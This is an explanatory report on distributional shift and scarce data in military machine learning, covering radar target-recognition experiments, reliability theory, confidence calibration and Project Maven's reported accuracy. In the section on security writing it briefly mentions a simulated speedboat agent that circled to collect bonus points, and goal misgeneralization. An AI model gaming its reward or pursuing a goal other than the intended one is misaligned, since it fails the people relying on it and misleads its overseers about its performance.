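# Distributional Shift and Scarce Battlefield Data in the Reliability Analysis of Military Machine Learning

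## What distributional shift means in military machine learning

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A model learns its rules from examples, so its error rate tends to rise when new cases differ from those examples. Armed forces want such models for tasks such as picking out vehicles in aerial and radar images. They have to build and test the models in peacetime, when they may not know where, in what season or against whom they will fight.

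### How a model learns and what a test score covers

Recognition systems usually learn by supervision. Engineers collect inputs, such as images, and people label each one with the correct answer. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. For each image, a training procedure compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, the answers mostly match the labels, even though no one has written down what a tank looks like.

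A recogniser can learn to use any regularity that separates one label from another, including regularities that have nothing to do with the vehicle. One example comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a 1990s US research programme whose radar pictures of military vehicles became the standard public test for automatic target recognition. Kechagias-Stamatis (2020) surveyed the work on those pictures and reported that their backgrounds correlate so strongly that a recogniser can score well even when the vehicle is absent from the scene.

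Reinforcement learning does not use labels. A program called an agent acts in an environment, often a simulator, and receives a number, the reward, based on the outcome. Training makes actions that led to high reward more frequent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, explained in a white paper for the defence community that such agents generate their own data through these interactions. The simulator therefore limits what an agent can learn from, and so does the agent's own behaviour, since it gathers no data on situations it never enters. The reward also has to express everything the designers want the agent to do. An objective or rule that designers give a system in training is usually called a specification.

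Engineers test a supervised model by counting its errors on labelled examples held back from training. In the usual MSTAR arrangement, the radar took 232 training images of one T-72 tank while looking down at 17 degrees, and 196 test images of the same tank at 15 degrees. If a model gets 20 out of 400 test images wrong, its estimated error rate e is 5 per cent. If the images are independent draws, the standard error for a sample of size n is √(e(1−e)/n), here about 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3 and 7 per cent.

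That is the true rate for images from the same source as the test images. Call this source P and the source of wartime images Q. The formula does not involve Q, so another ten thousand images from P would narrow the interval around the error rate on P without improving the estimate of the error rate on Q. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states that once the distribution of inputs differs, good performance on the training data guarantees nothing about performance on the new data. Likewise, an agent's average reward in a simulator does not guarantee its performance outside the simulator.

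### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x be an input and y its correct answer. The data come from a joint probability distribution P(x, y), which can be factored in two ways. The first is P(x)·P(y|x), the probability of each input times the probability of each answer given that input. The second is P(y)·P(x|y), the probability of each answer times the probability of each input given that answer. Statisticians classify distributional shifts by which of these factors change.

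Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, engineers might train a vehicle detector on summer images, and a unit might then use it in January. Snow changes almost every picture, but a human labeller would still mark a tank as a tank. The detector can fail because training fitted it to the correct answers only on summer images and did not constrain its output on snowy ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the simpler example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

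Label shift occurs when P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same, for example when targets look the same but appear less often. A detector might flag 90 per cent of the image patches that contain a target and, wrongly, 5 per cent of those that do not. If half the patches in a test set contain targets, about 95 per cent of the detector's alarms are right. If only one patch in a hundred contains a target, the detector correctly flags 90 out of 10,000 patches and wrongly flags 495, so about 15 per cent of its alarms are right. Its overall accuracy still rises from 92.5 to about 95 per cent, because it does better on empty patches and these are now more common, so a commander who watched only accuracy would see an improvement.

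*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, includes a mild form of label shift in its test missions for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Targets make up 60 per cent of the images in the "target-rich" mission and 30 per cent in the "target-poor" one. Under the rules, the recogniser receives no information about the proportion.

In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. For example, the correct label for a model of truck may be "civilian" because only farmers in the region drive it. If an armed group then starts to move ammunition in trucks of that model, a new picture may be identical to one in the training set but need a different label. The correct label also depends on how people define the task. For the AdaptSAPS missions, Wise and colleagues classed the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer as "confusers", objects that a recogniser ought to reject. Both are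 target classes in the usual ten-class MSTAR benchmark, which Kechagias-Stamatis describes.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift, its name for concept drift, as the hardest type of shift for any learning method, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the right answer is. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) includes a case in which the inputs have exactly the same distribution before and after the drift, so only fresh labels would reveal it. In the truck example, getting those labels requires somebody to find out what the trucks are carrying.

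The names for these shifts vary between fields. Researchers who work on data streams often call every kind of change "concept drift", and label shift is also known as "prior probability shift". *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) calls label shift "target shift", where "target" means the quantity the model predicts, not a military target.

Real cases also don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label, and *Online Label Shift* (2023) ties label shift to cases where the label causes the input. In target recognition, the vehicle produces the image, which suggests label shift, but the weather also affects the image by changing what a tank looks like. The winter example therefore counts as covariate shift only if each image still determines its label.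 Under deep snow, a tank and a truck may both look like white mounds, and the summer data contain no labeled white mounds for comparison. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in P(y|x) is ill-defined when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, as they do here. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, and the training data may offer no way to tell whether the concept has drifted for them.

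### Reliability under stated conditions

Engineers agreed on what reliability means long before they used machine learning. Adams, in *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, defines it as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure for a given time under given conditions, and adds that a reliability statement missing any of those parts is incomplete. His example is an aircraft navigation unit with a probability of 0.9991 of working as required for the next ten hours in flight. The US Defense Department's definition, which appears in the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), also ends with "under a prescribed set of conditions". Mean time to failure is a common measure for equipment that runs continuously and is not repaired.

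A single average can be misleading even in conventional reliability analysis. Adams compares two products with the same mean life of 100 hours. The one whose failures follow an exponential distribution has a 0.905 probability of surviving a ten-hour mission, while the one whose failures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours has a 0.988 probability. The armed forces also find conventional reliability hard to achieve. According to the National Research Council, half of the 52 systems that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reported on to Congress for 2006 to 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them.

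The stated conditions for a radio or an engine are things like temperature, humidity and vibration, which a laboratory can measure and set. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) points out that the training dataset also defines part of a learned model's operating environment, so an object missing from the dataset lies outside the conditions for which the system was meant. The stated conditions then amount to "images like these", and there is no agreed scale for likeness. An MSTAR image has 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 numbers. A change of season or a camouflage net alters thousands of them together, and nobody can tell from the pixel values where the safe conditions end.

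Even if someone could draw that boundary, how often each condition inside it occurs would also matter. Reliability engineers call the distribution of demands in use the operational profile, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that a test profile unlike the operational one can bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose a detector errs on 2 per cent of vehicles in the open and 30 per cent of vehicles under trees. A test with a tenth of the vehicles under trees gives an error rate of 4.8 per cent. If the opponent puts six vehicles in ten under trees, the rate rises to 18.8 per cent, although the detector's error rate in each setting is unchanged.

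*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) concludes that the classical formula cannot yet apply to AI agents, because they have no fixed distribution of demands and there is no agreed notion of failure. It treats this as a reason to work towards formal operating conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) states that a reliability claim is valid only with a well-specified "operational envelope" that covers input distributions, expected drift and adversarial conditions. Documenting this envelope is demanding even for a commercial product, and for a weapon it also requires a forecast of what the enemy will do.

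### How the concern reached security writing

Military engineers encountered distributional shift before today's learned models existed. The MSTAR programme collected its public radar images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) described conditions meant to reflect real battlefields: different viewing angles, moved turrets and other changes of configuration, partial concealment, and variation between vehicles of one type. They favoured recognisers that predict a target's radar signature from a physical model. They warned that recognisers that match against measured examples work only in the scenarios the reference database contains. Today's learned classifiers depend on examples in much the same way.

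The easier trials, with training and test images from similar viewing angles, became known as standard operating conditions, and the harder ones as extended operating conditions. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, reviewed three years of independent evaluations and how the evaluators chose their test conditions. Although this was a single dataset of parked vehicles, its users defined the conditions differently. By 2020 Kechagias-Stamatis had counted more than 17 versions of the standard trials in the literature and more than 33 of the extended ones, which made it difficult to compare methods directly. Around 2004, Wise and colleagues called unrepresentative training data a "fundamental problem" for target recognition and for almost any trained classifier.

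Machine-learning researchers outside defence began treating distributional shift as a safety problem in 2016, when a group that included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah listed robustness to it among the practical problems of preventing accidents. That same year, Amodei and Jack Clark, at OpenAI, described a simulated speedboat that circled to collect bonus points and never finished its race. EFF used that example in its 2018 white paper, where it told militaries that AI technologies "remain brittle" and that reinforcement-learning agents could behave very badly in conditions they had not been trained for.

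Policy writers adopted the word "brittle" for this problem. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained that brittle systems can fail suddenly and in extreme ways when used outside their intended bounds. He gave civilian examples, a self-driving car that steers into a barrier and a Go program that reportedly played poorly on a board of a different size. About a year later Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, listed brittleness among AI's risks to international security. In the same collection the engineer Missy Cummings argued that AI is likely to be extremely unreliable in situations never before encountered, and that war consists of such situations. These warnings describe the systems of their time. They reached a far larger audience than the radar papers had, but they were less precise, because they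 used one word for what the engineers had listed as separate conditions that a tester could vary.

Such warnings come from several kinds of institution. Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, and the United Nations has an Institute for Disarmament Research. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by an expert committee at the government's request, called it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. It also found that the US Air Force still tested new capabilities under the conditions it expected. Military test offices, such as the Air Force Test Center and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, have to turn these concerns into trials that a system can pass or fail.

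A system may also keep its skill in new conditions but use it to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. Did the analysts who warned of brittleness distinguish it from a loss of capability?

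## How accuracy falls when conditions change

### Shortcut features

A recogniser learns some regularities that belong to the vehicle, such as the outline of its turret, and others that come from the circumstances of the picture, such as the ground under the vehicle, the angle of the sensor or the season. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if a model relies on it although it has no real connection with what the model should recognise. Training does not separate shortcuts from proper features, because both reduce the error on the training images. The model starts to make mistakes once the shortcut stops predicting the label.

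Suppose a model must tell apart two equally common kinds of vehicle in pictures. The vehicle's shape indicates the right kind 90 per cent of the time. The background does so 99 per cent of the time, because the photographers found one kind mostly on grass and the other mostly on sand. If the two clues err independently, the background is right 11 times as often as the shape when they disagree. The most accurate model for these pictures therefore always follows the background, and it is right 99 per cent of the time. If both kinds of vehicle then appear equally often on grass and sand, the same model is right only half the time. A model that used only the shape would be right 90 per cent of the time in both settings, but it would score lower than the first model in tests on the original pictures.

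In the MSTAR radar images, the ground around a vehicle can help identify it. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern image network on the ten MSTAR vehicles under the standard conditions, and it classified 99.1 per cent of whole images correctly. Shaya then set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Another network, given only the central 64 by 64 pixels, scored 98.5 per cent.

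Shaya masked the training images as well as the test images, so these results measure how much information each region contains, not how much of it an ordinary network uses. Belloni and colleagues, whose work Shaya reviews, came closer to measuring use by training a classifier on whole images and then removing the ground from the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as far as when they masked the vehicle (27 per cent). Part of that fall may come from the blanks themselves, since the classifier had not been trained on images with missing regions.

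Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight neural networks relied on three regions of a radar image: the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, and treated the regions as the players. Starting from random noise, they restored the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged how much each one raised the network's score for the right answer. Clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the decision, depending on the network. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.19 per cent, also had the highest clutter share, nearly twice its share for the vehicle.

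The ground can help identify a vehicle in MSTAR even though all the scenes are flat grassland. Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation change its radar echo. They also found that each class had its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, and that these ratios matched between the training and test sets. When they artificially evened out the ratio, the clutter share fell, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

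It is less clear how much relying on the ground around the vehicles lowers accuracy within MSTAR itself. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) found that a model trained only on the vehicles did significantly better than one trained on whole images, but Shaya's network did slightly worse without the ground. The effect is easier to see when the ground changes. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in MSTAR test images, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

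### New scenes and new angles

MSTAR covers too few places to test a real change of scene. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a much larger radar collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle seen from several angles in different surroundings. In one of its official tests, a model trains on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then has to recognise the vehicles in a factory area, a town and woodland.

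In that test, Shaya's network scored 96.8 per cent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new scenes, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent. A network given only the background fell from 75.6 to 6.9 per cent, so what it had learned about the ground was of little use in the new scenes. A network given only a square around the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent on the new scenes, 8 points higher than the network given the whole image, so including the background reduced accuracy there.

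The background explains only a small part of the loss, however. Accuracy fell by 74 points with the background and by 64 points without it, from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. Some ground remained inside the square, which was 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle measured about 45. *ATRNet-STAR* also notes that the spacing of compass directions in its images varies by scene, so the test may combine a change of surroundings with a change in viewing direction. The result doesn't depend on one network. The official baselines that Shaya cites for ordinary radar images range from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent, and SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8 per cent in Shaya's version of the test.

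Shaya also isolated the effect of the depression angle, the angle below horizontal at which the radar points. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, whatever the angle, so differences in the amount of data could not explain the results. The table gives the accuracy of the networks trained on images from a single angle. Where the training and test angles match, accuracy was measured on held-out images.

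| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Across all the combinations that Shaya tried, including those with several training angles, mean accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help on average. When the test angle was 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 per cent, while training at 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 per cent, because half the images came from 15 degrees, the less useful angle.

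Changes in the length of radar shadows are a likely reason for the fall in accuracy, though Shaya did not test this. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a radar shadow of length h/tan(θ), where θ is the depression angle. A vehicle 2.5 metres high has a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15 degrees and 1.4 metres at 60 degrees. The standard MSTAR test changes the angle only from 17 to 15 degrees, which lengthens the shadow from 8.2 to 9.3 metres. A score of 99 per cent on that test therefore measures accuracy over a very small change in viewing angle.

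MSTAR's extended conditions include larger changes. In the most common of these trials, according to Kechagias-Stamatis, a recogniser trains on three vehicles at 17 degrees and has to identify the same three at 30 and 45 degrees. *Semi-Supervised SAR ATR Framework with Transductive Auxiliary Segmentation* (2023) reports 94.61 and 90.18 per cent under a large change of depression angle, with small numbers of labelled training images. These scores are not directly comparable with Shaya's, even though both trials change the angle, because a recogniser choosing among three vehicles would get a third of them right by guessing and has far fewer lookalikes to confuse.

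### Why stated confidence can stay high

Most classifiers compute a score for each known class, then convert the scores into shares that add up to one. If the scores are z₁ to z_K, the share for class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all K classes. Software usually displays the largest share as the model's confidence. The formula has no share for "none of these", and only the differences between scores matter. If an image of an unknown vehicle produces scores of 4, 0 and 0 for three known classes, the display shows 96 per cent, even if the vehicle looks little like the first class. Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, reports a warning from the vendor Sightline Intelligence that confidence scores indicate relative certainty and are not probabilities of being correct.

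Training tends to push these numbers up. The usual measure of error in training is the negative logarithm of the share for the correct class, which keeps falling as the share approaches one. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps between scores even after the model classifies every training image correctly.

Engineers can correct for this by rescaling the scores until, among test images with a stated confidence of 90 per cent, about 90 per cent are right. This correction, called calibration, holds for images from the same source as the test, like any test result. In the example with grass and sand, the model begins perfectly calibrated, with average confidence and accuracy both at 99 per cent. After the vehicles mix, it still computes odds of 891 to 1 when shape and background agree and 11 to 1 when they disagree. Its average confidence is still about 96 per cent, although its accuracy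 has fallen to 50 per cent. Nothing in the picture is unfamiliar. The grass looks like the grass in the training set, but it no longer indicates which vehicle is present.

A further experiment by Shaya shows how the sensor angle can become a shortcut of this kind. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on another ten types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised the 30 types 68.6 per cent of the time but the other ten only 9.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 22.4 per cent achieved by networks that had seen no vehicles at 60 degrees. They labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of the ten types as one of the 30, compared with the 75 per cent expected from uniform guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the networks associated the steep view itself with the types they had seen from that angle.

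An operator would see a system that did fairly well at 60 degrees and always produced the name of a real vehicle. Shaya describes these errors as confident identifications, but the experiment recorded only the name each network chose, not its confidence. The National Academies wrote more generally, in a 2023 report for the Air Force, that models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside their training distribution, and that sensor noise too faint for the human eye can confuse a system.

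### A bound on the error in new conditions

Learning theory can relate a model's error in new conditions to its error in the old ones. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for problems with two classes. With P and Q again as the sources of the test images and of the images in use, write ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) for the error rates of a model h on each. Then

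ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

An ordinary test estimates the error ε_P(h). The divergence d(P, Q) compares how often two models of the kind under consideration disagree on images from P with how often they disagree on images from Q. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of such models. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of ε_P and ε_Q that any single model of this kind could achieve.

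To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves the joint error λ = ε_P(h*) + ε_Q(h*). On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_Q(h) is at most ε_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on P by at most ½ d(P, Q). With only two classes, one of the models must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their rate of disagreement on P is at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

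Suppose a detector has an error rate of 2 per cent on summer images and its developers want a guarantee for winter. The bound adds half the divergence and λ to the summer error rate. Half the divergence equals 1 − 2η, where η is the lowest error rate at which a rule based on where two models disagree can tell summer images from winter ones in an equal mixture. Because snow is easy to spot, such a rule might make only 5 per cent errors. Half the divergence would then be at least 0.9, and the bound could guarantee only that the winter error rate will not exceed 92 per cent plus λ. To bring the guarantee below 15 per cent, even with λ at zero, η would have to be above 43.5 per cent, so the best rule could barely tell the seasons apart. Flexible networks can increase the divergence further, because a larger choice of models offers more pairs that might disagree.

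Measuring the joint error, λ, requires labelled images from Q. λ includes the effect of concept drift. If a tenth of all images show a truck whose correct label has changed from "civilian" to "military", no model can label the truck correctly on both P and Q. λ is then at least 0.1, even though the images look the same and the divergence is zero.

A small joint error does little to ensure accuracy in new conditions either. Shaya's network scored 90.8 per cent on the official test after training on images from all five ATRNet-STAR scenes, so a single network can handle all the scenes fairly well. The official split is random, however, which can put nearly identical views of a vehicle in both the training and test sets and inflate the score. A network of the same design trained on only two scenes scored only 22.8 per cent on the others. The theorem does not apply directly to forty classes,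 but the example shows that training on one condition can fail to find a model that works well for both, even when such a model exists.

The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so a detector with a bound of 92 per cent might still do perfectly well in the snow. Before a war, developers have no images from Q with which to estimate the divergence, and the opponent can partly determine what Q will be. In practice the theorem is mainly useful for identifying the two quantities that a test score leaves out, both of which depend on the conditions of use.

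### The effect on precision when targets are rare

Small changes in accuracy can matter a great deal to the people who act on a detector's alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If a fraction π of objects are targets, and the detector flags a fraction r of the targets and a fraction f of everything else, its precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the detector from the label-shift example moves to new terrain, where it finds 60 per cent of targets instead of 90 and its false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent.

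| | Targets found | False-alarm rate | Precision if half the objects are targets | Precision if 1 in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terrain | 90% | 5% | 95% | 15% |
| New terrain | 60% | 10% | 86% | 6% |

In a trial on the new terrain with equal numbers of targets and other objects, precision would fall from 95 to 86 per cent, which a programme manager might accept. In the field, with 100 targets among 10,000 objects, the detector now flags 60 targets and 990 other objects. Analysts have to check about 17 alarms for each real target they find, up from six or seven, and the detector misses 40 targets, up from ten.

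The model's confidence scores also become inaccurate. If engineers calibrated the alarms on the balanced set from the original terrain, the alarms would carry an average confidence of 95 per cent. The model computes confidence from the image alone, so it cannot allow for the rarity of targets in the new place. An operator there would still see an average confidence of 95 per cent on alarms that are right about one time in 17.

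### The Air Force test and the Project Maven figures

Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the best-known military case, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers first gave an experimental target recogniser data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. They then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the recogniser was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time. He blamed the training data.

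The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the case cannot show which change caused the poor result. Simpson did not give the number of images or define "accurate". For the original conditions, he said only that the program had performed well. The 90 per cent figure is the program's stated confidence, so the case does not show that accuracy fell from 90 to 25 per cent. Shaya's controlled measurements make the change of angle a plausible cause, but they cannot confirm it because they concern radar images of other vehicles.

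The story has also changed in retelling. Air Force Times, which dates the case to 2021, describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test in which developers supplied data from a second sensor, and doesn't mention operational use.

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for applying computer vision to drone and satellite imagery. *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), in the Kyiv Independent, cites Bloomberg's report that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 per cent and dropped to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the same reporting, attributes the 84 per cent to human analysts who worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that the system's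 success rate dropped in other environments.

These reports describe what one would expect when a model trained mostly on sand is used in snow, but they are press figures from a single origin. York refers to tanks and the other summary to "objects", so they may describe different tests. Neither gives the number of images or explains how the testers scored a partly correct answer. *The world this wiki*, a personal website, gives similar figures for Maven models, whose success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked against a background of jungle instead of dust. That claim needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

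Two reports of Maven's accuracy in its first months differ widely, but both can be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. A detector may identify 80 per cent of the objects in a trial and still raise mostly false alarms over empty terrain, as the precision example shows.

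Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it was "picking up everything". The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it. Kraus reports that Maven has improved considerably since then and that all the US armed services now use it. The 60 per cent figure was already public in 2024 and may not describe the models in use in 2026.

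### Comparison with the people and systems a model replaces

People also do worse in new conditions. Observers with infrared sights, for example, find distant vehicles much less often on hot days with light cloud, when patches of warm ground clutter the view. A commander choosing between a model and an analyst in January needs to know how each performs in January. The drop in the model's accuracy since July only helps the commander decide whether to trust the July test.

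The Maven figures allow part of this comparison. The soldiers scored 24 points higher than Maven in ordinary conditions, but York gives no score for them in snow. If their score also halved, to 42 per cent, they would still lead by 12 points. If it fell to 25 per cent, Maven would be ahead. The best-known figure for Maven in bad weather is therefore not enough to tell whether the Army would have done better to rely on people.

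According to Kraus, a key member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The 84 and 60 per cent figures contradict this as a general claim. The best example from Maven's supporters is a live raid in which an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is good evidence that people and models miss different things, which is a reason to use both, but one detection cannot show which misses more.

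*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the programme's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Which strikes relied on Maven is still classified, so the investigation cannot attribute particular harm in Somalia to the software. Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in a strike on it. A survivor told the broadcaster NPR that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A test of detection accuracy would count detecting the vehicle as a success even if its occupants were civilians, so a comparison based only on detections can miss the most important outcome, harm to civilians.

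When conditions change, a newer model does not always lose less accuracy than the older software it replaces. Kechagias-Stamatis reports that methods based on sparse representation, which describe a new image as a combination of a few stored ones, hold up relatively well when the depression angle changes. Methods that match individual points of strong radar reflection are unsuited to such changes, because those points depend heavily on the angle. An air force that chose a replacement by its accuracy under standard conditions could therefore gain a percentage point or two under those conditions but lose many more at a steeper angle.

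A model can be less safe than a group of analysts with the same error rate. If two analysts each err independently on 16 per cent of images, both are wrong on fewer than 3 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because real analysts find some of the same images hard. Two copies of a model with the same error rate would both be wrong on the full 16 per cent, because they give the same answer to the same image. An analyst can also decline to answer and ask for another picture, whereas a classifier that must choose among known vehicles always names one. A fair trial would test the analysts, the old software and the new model on the same images from the new conditions, and would count refusals and shared mistakes as well as individual errors.

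## Why battlefield training data are scarce and unrepresentative

Much of this loss of accuracy arises because an armed force has to train its models on images recorded before the war in which it will use them. Those images may include too few examples of an object, such as a new missile launcher, for a model to learn what the object looks like, or they may include millions of examples from the wrong terrain, season or opponent. More recordings from the same sources help only when the examples are too few.

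### Few examples and unrepresentative examples

Suppose a unit will use a detector half the time over open steppe and half the time over forest. The detector's error rate is 60 per cent on terrain missing from the training set, and 2 per cent plus 200/√n percentage points on terrain that appears in it, where n is the number of training images from that terrain. These figures are invented, but they follow a familiar pattern in which each extra image helps less than the one before.

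| Steppe images | Forest images | Error over steppe | Error over forest | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 12% | 60% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 4% | 60% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 2.2% | 60% | 31.1% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 12% | 8% |

Adding 990,000 steppe images to an initial 10,000 lowers the overall error rate by less than one percentage point, while adding 400 forest images instead lowers it by 24 points. With steppe images alone, the rate can never fall below 31 per cent.

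The number of video frames also overstates how much information a collection contains, because successive frames show the same vehicle from almost the same position. If frames come in groups of m from the same flight, and any two frames in a group have a correlation of ρ, then an average estimated from n frames is about as precise as one estimated from n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, five million frames are equivalent to about 99,000 independent ones.

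Variety helps only if it brings the training images closer to the conditions of use, as Shaya's experiments with mixed radar angles showed.

### Why armed forces see so little of a future war

Few countries have recently fought a well-equipped army, so few have recordings of such a war. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* notes that Ukraine's allies have no material comparable to Ukraine's. Analysts who build mathematical models of battles had the same difficulty long before machine learning. The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) says that past wars provide more accurate information about combat than any other source, but cannot predict future combat, if only because the weapons will differ. New weapons are a bigger problem for an image recogniser, which depends on what weapons look like, than for a battle model,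 which can still use the consistent patterns the institute finds in how people behave in combat.

The opponent's newest equipment is harder still to photograph, so a commander may have the fewest examples of the weapons that most worry the staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that developers need many labelled images of various submarines to train a model to detect enemy submarines. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits US federal departments for Congress.) A navy tries to keep a new submarine out of sight and may have built only one or two. A handful of pictures taken in port would be too few to learn from and would misrepresent how the submarine looks at sea.

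Exercises provide plenty of footage, which the organisers can label correctly because they know where they put each vehicle. But the vehicles are usually intact, often belong to the organisers' own side and appear on the same few ranges. Combat also involves wrecks, smoke and crews who expect to die if a drone finds them. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, apparently a reposted press article, contrasts soldiers, who work hard to blend into foliage, with pedestrians, who have no reason to fool a self-driving car. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the hypothetical example of a camera trained in the desert glare of a New Mexico missile range that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning, a problem that more footage from the same range would not solve.

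Real combat footage can be just as lopsided. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, US drones filmed insurgents who had few armoured vehicles, often in dry country, and Project Maven's training data emphasised deserts. Kostopoulos (2019) argues in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that data are not simply a collection of facts, because people choose what to collect and keep and how to organise it. A drone archive mostly contains what earlier commanders wanted to look at. The article on the Law in Action site gives the example of an autonomous weapon that is trained on Russian uniforms and will be less reliable against Chinese ones.

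### Labels, secrecy and separate systems

Armed forces also cannot use much of the data they record. For its 2022 audit, GAO interviewed officials from more than 20 Defense Department organisations and found that the department often lacked usable data for training AI. Officials in the Pentagon's research and engineering office said that when a weapon programme reported having data, the data were typically unusable, often because they were raw and unlabelled. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, thought labelling all existing data would be too hard and wanted the department to encourage programmes to store new data in a standard format that AI systems could use. An acquisition official suggested building each new weapon platform with a variety of sensors to collect training data.

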